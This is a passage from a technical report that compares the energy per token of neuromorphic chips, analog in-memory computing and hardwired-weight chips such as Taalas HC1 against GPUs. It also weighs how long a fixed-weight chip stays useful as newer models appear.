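No chip has demonstrated this saving. Pan and colleagues ran the models on GPUs, counted an average of 1.13 spikes per value, and multiplied that by the 0.03 picojoules needed for an 8-bit addition. The result, 0.034 picojoules, is 43 times less than the energy for a 16-bit multiplication and addition, but only about 7 times less than for an 8-bit multiplication and addition. They note that these estimates assume ideal hardware.

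The calculation also leaves out the energy used to fetch the weights. About 18% of the signals are completely silent, so a chip could skip fetching that share of the weights. Fetching an 8-bit weight from memory outside the chip takes about 27 picojoules, by the figures given earlier. With fetching included, a spiking model serving a single user would use only about 19% less energy than an ordinary 8-bit model. Keeping the weights on the chip would reduce the fetching energy, but it would also do so for an ordinary model, as it does on NorthPole.

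A newer version, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea in more detail. It designed and simulated two comparable circuits, one for a 5-billion-weight spiking model and one for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, using real data from the model. The spiking circuit used 46.5% to 48.1% less power and took up 70.6% less area.

Simulating a whole circuit reduced the estimated saving over 8-bit arithmetic from a factor of seven to a factor of two. The saving may be smaller still, because the researchers report power rather than energy per token. The spiking circuit takes in each number one bit at a time, and if that makes it slower than the ordinary circuit, it will use more energy per token than the power figures suggest.

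Other work from 2026 doesn't provide a clear measurement either. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates energy per token from counts of operations and memory transfers, without running a neuromorphic chip. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) describes tests of a partly neuromorphic model on real hardware. A card with a reconfigurable chip read a 256-token prompt in 0.42 seconds, compared with 3 seconds on a small ARM computer. But the card's energy figures cover only the card, while the computer's include its mains adapter.

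### Why language models benefit less

Researchers in the field mostly blame immature hardware and software. Loihi 2 and NorthPole are research prototypes. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues also prepared a GPU version of their model because neuromorphic hardware is not yet widely available. Companies have spent years tuning language models for GPUs, whereas Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for each type of neuron. If they reached their one-chip estimate, Loihi 2 would use about a twelfth as much energy as the Jetson.

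Sceptics think the problem lies in the models. A typical language model does dense arithmetic, in which nearly every number matters for every token, and GPUs are very good at this. Xu and colleagues point out that converting such a model to spikes adds work and may leave it less sparse than expected. In the SpikingBrain models, for example, neurons fire on about 31% of time steps in the 7-billion-weight model and 36% in the newer one, roughly six times the limit of 5.7%. Batching also gives a busy GPU much of the benefit of keeping memory beside computation.

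Both explanations are probably right, but about different parts of the neuromorphic approach. The results from NorthPole and Loihi 2 suggest that keeping memory beside computation saves energy when a chip serves few users or must respond quickly, and better engineering could increase that saving. Analog memory devices take the same idea further. There is much less evidence that spikes save energy. NorthPole doesn't use them, and the neurons in the Loihi 2 language model exchange 16-bit numbers instead of binary spikes.

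Better chips and software won't make a dense model's neurons fire less often. For that, researchers would have to train a model that performs as well as an ordinary one while most of its neurons stay inactive. This model would also have to beat mixture of experts, another kind of sparsity, which already works on GPUs.

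## How much energy does computing inside analog memory save?

Analog in-memory computing uses currents and voltages to multiply inside the memory cells that hold a model's weights, so the chip never has to fetch the weights. Based on simulations, researchers project that it could make language models 40 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as they are on GPUs. By 2025, researchers had run only networks with fewer than 50 million weights on physical analog chips, while the language model gpt-oss-120b has over 2,000 times as many.

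### How a crossbar multiplies

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through the cell. The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. By Kirchhoff's law, the currents flowing into a column add up, so the column's total current is the sum of the products.

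Suppose a layer has inputs of 2 and 1. The chip represents each unit of input as 0.1 volts and each unit of weight as 10 microsiemens (µS) of conductance, so each microamp (µA) of current counts as 1 in the answer.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 30 µS gives 6 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 20 µS gives 2 µA | 40 µS gives 4 µA |
| **Total current** | **4 µA** | **10 µA** |

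The answers are 4 and 10, the same as 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 and 2 × 3 + 1 × 4. A conductance can't be negative, so many chips store each weight as the difference between two cells' conductances. For example, a weight of −3 could be 10 µS minus 40 µS.

The crossbar does all its multiplications at once. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulates crossbars with 512 rows and 512 columns, each of which does 262,144 multiplications in a single step. Holding all of gpt-oss-120b would take about 446,000 crossbars of that size.

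### Memory devices and their errors

*Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science* notes that computing inside analog memory needs memory cells that are small and can hold many different conductances. Most of the work on language models uses three kinds of cell.

| Device | How it stores a number | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | In a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when disordered | Imprecise writing, noise, and conductance that falls over time |
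| Resistive memory | In a thin film whose resistance changes with voltage pulses | Imprecise writing, noise and drift |
| Gain cell | As charge on a tiny capacitor | Charge that leaks away within milliseconds or seconds |

To write a weight into phase-change memory, the chip sends a pulse, reads the result and corrects it, often several times. Some error always remains. The value also fluctuates slightly at each reading and drifts over the following days. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, a weight has an effective precision of only about 4 bits one day after programming. *High Precision Close to Analog Programming of PCM Cells* describes a writing method that reduces the initial error, tested on an STMicroelectronics chip.

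Phase-change and resistive memory keep their contents without power, but writing to them is slow, takes a lot of energy and gradually wears them out. This matters little for weights, which seldom change, but it rules out using these devices for the KV cache, which the model updates with every token. Retraining the stored weights is also impractical, so *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) leaves them fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Analog cells can't register very small changes, so the method adds up changes to the adapter until they are large enough to write.

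### How much accuracy language models lose

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) tested two language models in simulation, using errors measured on IBM's 64-core phase-change chip. They then trained a copy of each model to tolerate the errors. Each original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, and its copy learned to reproduce the original's predictions while the training program added random errors to the copy's weights.

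The program also capped the largest weights. Otherwise, a few very large weights would take up most of the conductance range and squeeze the rest into its lowest part, where the noise is large compared with their values.

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by rearranging the calculation. Suppose one of 64 outputs is 8 and the others are 0. Their method mixes the outputs so that all 64 have a size of 1, and a digital circuit reverses the mixing afterwards. The analog circuits then cover only an eighth of the range, so they can measure each value more finely. The method adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

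Each score in the table is an average over a set of standard tests. The two studies used different sets, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Simulated model | Original score | With analog errors | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, phase-change memory (Büchel and colleagues) | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Phi-3-mini, phase-change memory (Büchel and colleagues) | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
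| Phi-4, resistive memory (Karfakis and Gupta) | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

Phi-4 has 14 billion weights and Phi-3-mini has about 4 billion. Phi-4's score falls much further before correction, partly because its test included imprecise output converters. The uncorrected scores in the other two rows reflect only errors in the weights. Karfakis and Gupta also found that their method works better on larger models, which is encouraging for human-level AI.

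An analog chip's energy use should be compared with that of a digital chip using 4-bit weights, rather than 16-bit ones, because Phi-3-mini is about as accurate in analog memory as it is with 4-bit digital weights. It scored 66.2% in analog memory and between 63.3% and 67.6% with 4-bit digital weights, depending on the method. The version trained for analog memory scored 66.6% when Büchel and colleagues rounded its weights to 4 bits for digital hardware. The study did not measure energy.

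### Why converting signals takes so much energy

The rest of the computer is digital, so every crossbar needs converters. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage or a pulse, and an analog-to-digital converter turns each column's current into a number.

The output converters are the harder problem. With 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 512 rows, recording a column's total exactly could take 21 bits. A digital chip can keep all 21, but Karfakis and Gupta assume converters with only 4 to 8 bits, because more precise ones need so much energy and space. Büchel and colleagues note that an analog circuit's power use rises exponentially with its precision. If each extra bit doubled the energy, an 8-bit converter would use 16 times as much as a 4-bit one.

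Larger crossbars use less conversion energy per multiplication, because doubling the number of rows and columns quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the conversions. But voltage drops along the wires, so cells at the far end of a large crossbar give less accurate results. Adding more products in each column also makes the total harder to measure precisely.

The converters and other surrounding circuits also take up a lot of room on the chip. *Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (2026) proposes a design in which several experts share them.

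### Whole systems save less than crossbars

A crossbar handles only multiplication by fixed weights. Most designs leave attention and several smaller steps to digital processors, and the chip also has to move numbers between those processors and the crossbars. IBM Research's talk *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency* describes how such steps can become the bottleneck. Xu and colleagues warn that converters, calibration and the parts of a model that stay digital can cancel out the energy savings.

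If multiplying by weights takes 90% of a system's energy and crossbars cut that part by a factor of 100, the system's total energy falls from 100 units to 10.9, a ninefold saving. Even crossbars that used no energy could reduce the total only tenfold.

Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that whole analog systems could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, for models small enough to fit. The A100 dates from 2020, so the advantage over a current GPU would be smaller.

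The largest projection for a complete language model comes from Büchel and colleagues, who write that analog memory stacked in many layers could run mixture-of-experts models with up to 1,000 times the energy efficiency of the best GPUs. They cite an earlier IBM study also led by Büchel, *Efficient scaling of large language models with mixture of experts* (2025), which simulated ordinary and mixture-of-experts models on a simplified version of the hardware. In the simulations, the mixture-of-experts models suited the hardware better and still performed well with typical analog noise.

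Stacked analog memory suits mixture-of-experts models. If the layers in a stack share one set of converters, only one layer can compute at once. That would slow down an ordinary model much more than a mixture of experts, which uses few of its weights at a time. Every expert is also already stored in the memory, so a batch that needs many different experts doesn't require fetching extra weights.

The factor of 1,000 depends on how many users the GPU serves at once. By the earlier estimates for gpt-oss-120b, an H100 uses 7 to 19 times as much energy per token when serving one user as when serving 100. A system 1,000 times as efficient as a GPU serving one user would therefore be about 50 to 150 times as efficient as a GPU serving 100.

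An analog chip, like any chip that avoids fetching weights, would also have to use little power when idle. Memory that needs no power to hold its contents should help, since the chip can switch off crossbars it isn't using.

### Attention in gain cells

*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes analog circuits for attention, which most other designs compute digitally. The circuits store the KV cache in gain cells, which the chip can rewrite in 10 nanoseconds.

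Each attention head (a unit that retrieves information from earlier text) has two sets of crossbars. The first set compares the newest token with each of the last 1,024 tokens. Its output currents become pulses that last longer for closer matches. These pulses go straight into the second set, which uses them to combine the stored information about those tokens. A counter then measures the final pulses, so the design needs no conventional analog-to-digital converters.

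Leroux and colleagues simulated the circuits and tested their effect on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The version with 124 million weights averaged 41.8% on standard tests, compared with 43.0% for the public model. The version with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.7%, compared with 55.1%. They attribute these gaps to differences in training, because ordinary models they trained themselves did slightly worse than the analog versions.

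Each head uses 6.1 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per token. Even without converters, most of that energy, about 4 nanojoules, goes to the digital control and routing circuits around the crossbars. The crossbars and pulse circuits use 1.8 nanojoules, and writing new values into the cells uses the rest.

Leroux and colleagues report that the design uses 70,000 times less energy for attention than an H100. They measured the GPU while it ran 12 attention heads for a single request, with a cache of only about 3 megabytes, which is a very small workload for such a large chip. The table compares the analog design with more demanding baselines. Its last three rows are estimates based on the energy figures given earlier for reading and multiplying numbers.

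| 12 attention heads, 1,024 earlier tokens | Microjoules per token | Compared with analog |
|---|---|---|
| Analog design, simulated | 0.073 | 1 |
| H100, measured | 5,100 | 70,000 times |
| Only reading a 16-bit cache from HBM | 87 | 1,200 times |
| Reading a 16-bit cache on the chip and multiplying | 1.5 | 20 times |
| The same with 4-bit numbers | 0.35 | 5 times |

The 4-bit row is the closest match, because the analog cells store only eight levels, or 3 bits. The digital estimates leave out control circuits, and leaving them out of the analog design too would raise its advantage over the 4-bit version from 5 times to about 13. Most of the factor of 70,000 therefore comes from how badly a large GPU suits this small test, though the remaining saving would still be useful.

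Attention also uses only a small part of the total energy in short conversations. With one user and 2,000 tokens of text, reading the KV cache takes about 0.2% of the energy gpt-oss-120b uses on an H100. That share grows with longer texts, but so does the space the cache needs. In Leroux and colleagues' layout, a head with room for 1,024 tokens covers half a square millimetre. At that density, the cache for gpt-oss-120b's maximum text length would cover about 9,200 square millimetres, more than ten times the area of an H100. Stacking the cells in layers could reduce this area considerably.

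Leakage is another difficulty, because the simulated silicon cells lose about two thirds of their charge in 5 milliseconds. The attention circuits are so fast that the cells storing the oldest of 1,024 tokens would lose only about 15% if the rest of the model took no time. But if each token took 5.6 milliseconds, as estimated for gpt-oss-120b on an H100, a cell would lose most of its charge before the next token was processed. Newer cells made with metal oxides can hold charge 1,000 times longer. At that speed, even these would lose about two thirds of their charge over 1,024 tokens, so the chip would have to refresh them or run the whole model much faster.

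### What has run on real chips

IBM's 64-core HERMES chip is among the most advanced analog chips researchers have tested. IBM Research reports that it performs 400 billion operations per second per square millimetre, more than 15 times as many as earlier chips based on resistive memory, but its energy efficiency is comparable to theirs.

*Analogue in-memory computing coming of age*, a post about the chip, describes a text-generating network that used all 64 cores and scored exactly as well as it did in ordinary software. This is good evidence that analog errors are manageable in small networks. According to the post, chips that can run a task from start to finish will need further advances.

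According to Büchel and colleagues, the networks that researchers had successfully tested on analog chips had fewer than 50 million weights. Most of these networks were for tasks such as recognising images or speech. Karfakis and Gupta also cite a 2025 demonstration in which An Chen and colleagues ran the language model ALBERT on an analog chip. ALBERT is designed to analyse text rather than write it, and its standard small version has about 12 million weights.

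Larger models have so far been tested mainly in simulations. Karfakis and Gupta's November 2026 results for Phi-4 also come from simulation, and the researchers left the effect on a whole system's energy use to future work. Digital chips that keep memory beside computation are much further along. IBM's NorthPole has run a model with 8 billion weights, at least 160 times as many as the analog networks that Büchel and colleagues describe.

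## How much energy is saved by building a model's weights into the chip?

Building a model's weights into a chip saves the most energy when one person wants fast answers. The Canadian start-up Taalas has made a chip that runs a small language model for a single user on about 0.012 joules per token, roughly a hundredth of what a GPU needs when it also serves one user. A GPU that serves many users needs only three to five times as much energy per token as the Taalas chip. Researchers in China have designed a much larger system for gpt-oss-120b, and calculate that it would be 1,047 times as energy-efficient as an H100. Most of that advantage disappears when the H100 is also serving many users.

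### Why a fixed weight takes less energy

A multiplier in an ordinary chip has to work for any two numbers. If one of the numbers never changes, most of the circuit is unnecessary. In binary, multiplying by 2 shifts the digits one place to the left, which only requires connecting the wires differently. Multiplying by 3 takes one shift and one addition, and multiplying by zero needs no circuit. Liu and colleagues report that a circuit for multiplying by a fixed 4-bit weight needs 42.5 transistors on average, about a sixth as many as a general 4-bit multiplier.

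The chip also saves the energy for fetching the weight, which can be over a thousand times the energy for a 4-bit operation.

When a GPU serves one person, it uses most of its energy while waiting. Hardwiring can also remove much of this waiting, because all the weights are available at once and no outside processor has to start each small calculation.

*Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on fixed hardware for large networks, traces the idea of building weights into the chip back to the 1980s. The main obstacle has been size, because a hardwired chip needs separate circuits for every weight, whereas a GPU reuses the same multipliers for different weights. Liu and colleagues calculate that a simple version, with a fixed multiplier and an adder for each weight, would take at least 200 transistors per weight. For gpt-oss-120b, that comes to about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon,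 more than 200 times the area of an H100.

### Memory cells or metal wires

One way to save space is to store the weights in read-only memory (ROM). The manufacturer fixes the contents of ROM by how it connects each cell, and a cell can be a single transistor. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each end of a transistor connects to one of three wires, one for each value, so a single transistor stores two weights.

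To use a weight, the chip reads the voltage at one end of the transistor. If the weight is 1, the chip adds the input to a running total, and if it is −1, the chip subtracts it. If the weight is 0, the adder stays off for that step. The weights still have to travel a short distance to the adder. Many weights use the same adder in turn, so the adders and other surrounding circuits take up only 4.8% of the memory block's area.

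Taalas also uses ROM but keeps the details secret. In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Taalas chief executive Ljubisa Bajic says that a single transistor can store four bits and also do the multiplication. He describes the method as fully digital, so it should avoid the errors of analog memory.

Liu and colleagues instead store the weights in the metal wires above the transistors. Each wire carries an input to the part of the chip that handles its weight's value, so the wire's route is what records the weight. They compared three ways of storing a small table of 131,072 weights:

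| | Area |
|---|---|
| Ordinary on-chip memory, without multipliers | 1 |
| A fixed multiplier for each weight | 14.3 |
| Metal wiring, including the circuits that do the arithmetic | 0.95 |

The wired version can do the whole calculation in slightly less space than ordinary memory needs just to hold the weights. In simulation, it also used the least energy of the three. The fixed multipliers also avoid fetching weights, but they cover so much silicon that current leaking through it cancels part of the saving.

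Taalas's chip holds about 10 million weights per square millimetre and Liu and colleagues' design about 9 million, averaged over the whole chip. The simple version would hold fewer than one million. The difference between the two designs doesn't show that one method is better, because their manufacturing processes and the precision of their weights also differ.

### Taalas's HC1

Taalas announced its first chip, HC1, in February 2026, and the chip company AMD agreed to buy Taalas that August, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports. HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. According to Taalas, the chip has 53 billion transistors and an area of 815 square millimetres, almost the same as an H100's. It has no HBM. Rewritable memory on the chip holds the KV cache and any adapter a customer adds.

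HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user when the prompt and answer are each 1,000 tokens long. Bajic told The Next Platform that a card with one chip draws about 200 watts. Dividing 200 joules per second by 17,000 tokens per second gives about 0.012 joules per token. A server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts, or 250 watts per card, which raises the figure to about 0.015 joules per token.

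The speed and power figures both come from the company. A person's brain uses about 6 joules in the time it takes to say one token, which would be enough energy for HC1 to write 500 tokens.

However, a person's tokens are worth more, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that falls far short of doing the mental work of a competent adult. HC1 also runs a weakened version of it, since Taalas stored some weights with 3 bits and others with 6 to fit the model on the chip. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model somewhat worse than it is on a GPU. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor who has worked on the company's models, says the compression "clearly impacts model quality". Neither article gives test scores. Taalas plans to use standard 4-bit weights in its next generation of chips, which should reduce the problem.

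### Independent tests of the speed

Outsiders have confirmed roughly how fast HC1 is, because Taalas runs a public chatbot on it. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions and almost 20,000 for "what is 2+2?".

CNX Software also asked the chatbot for a 100-page book about the meaning of life. The chatbot produced only a 14-chapter outline, which took 0.064 seconds. At 200 watts, that uses about 13 joules, as much as a brain uses in two thirds of a second.

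These tests relied on the chatbot's own speed display, though the answers visibly appear almost at once. Neither test measured power, and heise online noted at the time that there were no independent third-party measurements. Outsiders have therefore roughly checked the speed behind the figure of 0.012 joules per token, but not the power. Any error in the power would change the result in proportion, so if the card drew 400 watts, each token would take 0.024 joules.

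### HC1 compared with GPUs

Taalas states that HC1 uses a tenth as much power as existing systems. SiliconANGLE reports that the comparison is with Nvidia's H200 and that HC1 runs 73 times as fast. The speed ratio agrees with heise online's figure of about 230 tokens per second for the H200. The power ratio is harder to understand, because an H200 is rated at 700 watts and HC1's 200 watts is between a quarter and a third of that. Counting the rest of the server might explain some of the difference.

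Working out the energy per token directly is safer. An H200 generating 230 tokens per second would use about 3 joules per token at its full 700 watts. It would use about 1 joule if it drew only 34% of that power, the share Adiletta and colleagues measured on H100s generating text. HC1 uses 1/260 to 1/90 as much energy per token, but the gap is this large only because the H200 is serving one person.

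Dust42, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, cites an Nvidia figure of about 12,000 tokens per second for a busy H200 GPU running a slightly larger Llama 2 model, probably with more than a hundred requests at once. At full power, the GPU would use 0.06 joules per token, or about 0.04 after scaling down to 8 billion weights.

| | Tokens per second, all users | Joules per token | Compared with HC1 |
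|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, one user | 17,000 | 0.012 | 1 |
| H200, one user | 230 | 1–3 | 90–260 times |
| H200, probably over 100 users | 12,000 | 0.04–0.06 | 3–5 times |

The comparison in the last row is weak because the model, precision and text length all differ. A newer GPU with 4-bit weights would probably narrow the gap in energy use, while making HC1 with a newer process would widen it. HC1's energy per token might also be lower if it served several users at once, since its speed is given per user.

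HC1 seems to improve on the trade-off that GPUs offer between speed and efficiency, although the comment on Hacker News concludes that it probably doesn't. If the H200 divides 12,000 tokens per second among 100 users, each gets 120, while HC1 gives one user 17,000 and still uses less energy per token.

HC1 performs little more arithmetic per joule than current AI chips do at their peak. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, so at 0.012 joules per token HC1 performs 1.4 trillion operations per joule, compared with a trillion for current chips. But GPUs get near their peak efficiency only when they are busy, while HC1 reaches this efficiency with one user.

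Fitting a whole model on one chip, as HC1 does, saves energy. IBM's NorthPole uses rewritable memory, which takes up far more space than HC1's built-in weights, so DeBole and colleagues needed 84 NorthPole cards to run a model of the same size. HC1 uses about a 65th as much energy per token as their system, counting the servers in both cases. Some of this difference is due to NorthPole's older manufacturing process.

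Some of HC1's advantage may come from designing the chip around one model rather than from fixing the weights. *Exstill* (2026) proposes a chip that has one model's architecture built in but loads its weights from memory, as ordinary chips do, so that owners can replace them. It argues that this keeps most of the benefit of a dedicated chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño runs different models, yet at high speed it uses about a fiftieth as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB200, which suggests that large energy savings don't always require fixed weights.

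### How the Hardwired-Neurons design works

Liu and colleagues designed the Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit for gpt-oss-120b, a far more capable model than Llama 3.1 8B. The system saves space by rearranging the arithmetic so that inputs with the same weight share one multiplier.

Suppose an artificial neuron has the inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4, and their weights are 2, −1, 2 and −1. An ordinary chip does four multiplications and adds the results: 6 − 5 + 4 − 4 = 1. The hardwired version takes these steps:

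1. **Route.** Wires carry the inputs 3 and 2 to a region of the chip that handles the weight 2, and the inputs 5 and 4 to another that handles −1.
2. **Count.** The inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest. In binary, 3 is 11 and 2 is 10. The first region counts one 1 among the lowest digits and two among the next, each worth 2, so its total is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The other region's total is 9.
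3. **Multiply.** Each region multiplies its total by its weight, giving 10 and −9.
4. **Sum.** A small adder combines the results: 10 − 9 = 1.

Two multiplications have replaced four. The saving is much greater in the real model. A typical neuron there has 2,880 inputs, but a 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values, so the neuron needs only 16 small multipliers.

The number of inputs with each weight varies from neuron to neuron, so the counters need spare capacity. They come in blocks of 32 inputs, so 90 blocks would be just enough for 2,880 inputs. The design has 106, one extra for each of the 16 regions. Because of this spare capacity, all the chips can have identical transistors and lower wiring. Only four upper metal layers differ, which greatly reduces the cost of making a new version.

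The full system has 16 chips with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres. Each chip holds 8 of the 128 experts in every layer of the model. Each chip also has 320 megabytes of rewritable memory for the KV cache, and uses HBM when that memory is full.

Each layer has its own circuits, and the design splits each layer's work into six stages. The 36 layers therefore have 216 stages, each of which can work on a different conversation. When all the stages are busy, the system generates 249,960 tokens per second, or about 1,160 for each of 216 users. It draws 6.9 kilowatts, so each token takes 0.028 joules.

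These results are simulated. Liu and colleagues laid out the circuits in detail, checked that the layout met the manufacturer's rules and could run at a billion steps per second, and estimated its power from simulated activity. They used a separate simulator for communication between the chips. They have not built the system, so nobody has measured its speed or power use. It could use more energy than estimated. Abreu and colleagues found that 24 Loihi 2 chips used seven times as much energy per token as a test of one chip had suggested.

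### Testing the claim of 1,047 times

The claim that the design is 1,047 times as efficient as an H100 depends on a very weak result for the H100. Liu and colleagues measured 45 tokens per second at 1.3 kilowatts, or 29 joules per token. They say they tuned each system to maximize total output, but 45 tokens per second is only a quarter of the 180 estimated earlier for an H100 running the same model for a single user. The comparison is therefore between a hardwired system handling 216 conversations and a GPU performing below the estimate for one.

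The table repeats the calculation with better baselines. Every row except the first includes only the AI chips' energy use. The 16 hardwired chips draw 4.9 of the system's 6.9 kilowatts, which works out to 0.020 joules per token.

| Baseline | Joules per token, GPU | Joules per token, hardwired | Hardwired advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 as measured by Liu and colleagues, whole system | 29 | 0.028 | 1,047 times |
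| H100 with 1 request (estimate) | 1.3 | 0.020 | 65 times |
| H100 with 100 requests (estimate) | 0.07–0.19 | 0.020 | 4–10 times |
| GB200 at its top speed for one user, long prompts | 21 | 0.18 | 120 times |
| GB200 at its most efficient, long prompts | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.1 times |

The last two rows use OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-120b, where the prompts are so long that the system processes nine tokens for every one it writes. A GPU saves energy on prompts by fetching each weight once for many tokens, but the hardwired design doesn't fetch weights, so it can't save energy this way. It sends prompt tokens through the same 216 stages as answer tokens, so reading a token probably takes about as much energy as writing one. At 0.020 joules per token, processing nine tokens takes 0.18 joules per answer token, without allowing for the larger KV cache.

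By this rough estimate, hardwiring saves almost no energy compared with a busy GB200 when prompts are long. Jalapeño, at 0.11 joules, would use less energy than either. Liu and colleagues based the hardwired design on the H100's generation of technology, so newer manufacturing could make it more efficient. OpenAI's figures for the GB200 and Jalapeño use rated power, which probably makes both look less efficient than they are.

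The hardwired design's main advantage is speed. Each user gets about 1,160 tokens per second. The GB200 reaches less than half that speed, and needs over 100 times as much energy per token as the hardwired design to reach it. Even at that speed, Jalapeño uses only about twice as much energy as the hardwired design.

### What uses the remaining energy

Liu and colleagues also break down each chip's power. The right-hand column shows this as energy per token, in millijoules (thousandths of a joule).

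| Part of the chip | Share of power | Millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired weights and their arithmetic | 25% | 4.9 |
| On-chip memory, mainly for the KV cache | 28% | 5.5 |
| Link to HBM | 20% | 4.0 |
| Communication between chips | 16% | 3.2 |
| Attention and other calculations without fixed weights | 11% | 2.1 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **19.7** |

The hardwired weights take up 69% of each chip's area but use only a quarter of its power, because the model uses 4 of its 128 experts at a time. By the earlier estimates, a busy H100 uses about 27 millijoules per token to fetch weights and do arithmetic, and hardwiring cuts this to about 5 millijoules.

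After that, better weight circuits can't save much more. Even if the hardwired weights used no energy, the chips would still need 14.8 millijoules per token, only a quarter less. For the whole system, including the 2 kilowatts used outside the chips, the saving would be 18%. Most of the remaining energy goes to moving data and to the KV cache, which holds the model's memory of the conversation. Hardwiring can't help with the cache because its contents change with every token.

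Long texts make this worse. Liu and colleagues' results are for texts of 2,000 tokens. At gpt-oss-120b's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, one conversation's cache would nearly fill the on-chip memory of all 16 chips. Other conversations' caches would have to go in HBM, and reading one of that size would take about 0.13 joules per token, nearly seven times the chips' total energy use per token in the original test. Coding agents often work with texts at least that long, so they would benefit much less from hardwired weights than ordinary chatbots.

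Zhang and colleagues' BitROM design reduces this problem for small devices with short conversations. Because a model rereads the whole conversation for each new token, it reads the earliest tokens most often. BitROM keeps the cache for those tokens on the chip and the rest in outside memory. In a text of 128 tokens, storing the first 32 on the chip cuts reads from outside memory by 43.6%. The on-chip cells lose their charge over time, but reading a cell refreshes it. As long as the model generates a token at least every 64 milliseconds, the chip needs no extra energy to refresh them.

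In simulation, BitROM performs 20.8 trillion operations per joule, even with a manufacturing process that is several generations old. A comparison chip without ROM is more than twice as efficient after adjusting for its newer process, but it has to load its weights from memory. For a model with a billion weights, fetching them from HBM would take about 0.006 joules per token, more than 50 times what BitROM uses to multiply by them. This favours hardwiring for a device with one user, although the HBM figure is only a guide because small devices normally use other kinds of memory.

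BitROM's size is less clear. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the weights of a model with about a billion parameters would cover 16.7 square centimetres in a newer manufacturing process, twice the area of HC1. The density they report for the older process implies only a few square centimetres, so at least one of these figures seems wrong.

### Larger models and few users

HC1 is efficient when serving one user partly because its model fits on a single chip. A larger model needs many chips, and with only one user, most of them are idle at any moment.

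Liu and colleagues' design would use much more energy per token when serving only one conversation. Their power figures are for a system with all 216 stages busy. With one conversation, only one stage would be active at a time, and the system would generate about 1,160 tokens per second. If the chips still drew 4.9 kilowatts, each token would take 4.3 joules, more than three times the estimate for an H100 with one user. The figure would be lower if the idle circuits drew less power, but the links, memory and leaking transistors would still draw some.

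Taalas expects its next chip design, HC2, to hold up to 20 billion weights. The Next Platform estimates that DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion, would need around 35 cards, with each token passing through them in turn. In simulations reported by The Kaitchup, such a system writes about 12,000 tokens per second for one user. If each card drew 200 watts, as HC1 does, the system would use 7 kilowatts, or about 0.6 joules per token.

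That is 50 times HC1's figure, but far less than the 76 joules that Nvidia's GB300 uses for the same model at its top speed for one user. It is close to the 0.76 joules that the GB300 uses at its most efficient, with many users and long prompts. If several people shared the hardwired system, more of its cards would work at once and each token would take less energy.

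## Can a chip with fixed weights stay useful?

A chip with fixed weights can probably stay useful for a year or more if many people keep using its model, though it will usually be behind the newest models. Users can add new information to its prompt, and adapters can add some new skills. Replacing the model requires making new chips. For the hardwired gpt-oss-120b design, Liu and colleagues estimate that new weights would cost $44.3 million, about as much as owning and running 2,500 H100s for a year.

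### How quickly models go out of date

HC1 was already behind when Taalas announced it in February 2026, because it runs a model that Meta had released 19 months earlier, in July 2024. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, took this as a sign that building a new model into a chip takes a long time. Less than seven weeks later, Willison wrote about a newer Meta model, Muse Spark.

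Other developers have been about as quick. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b that August. Benchmarks in 2026 already used the successors DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

METR found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which gives a rough idea of how far a chip with fixed weights falls behind during a delay. At that rate, the newest models can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long after two months, and ten times as long after a year.

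However, people don't always switch to the newest model. ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips* points out that the gpt-oss models are still in use, though they are well behind the best models of their size. Once companies build their workflows around a model, demand for it can last for some time.

### The time and cost of an update

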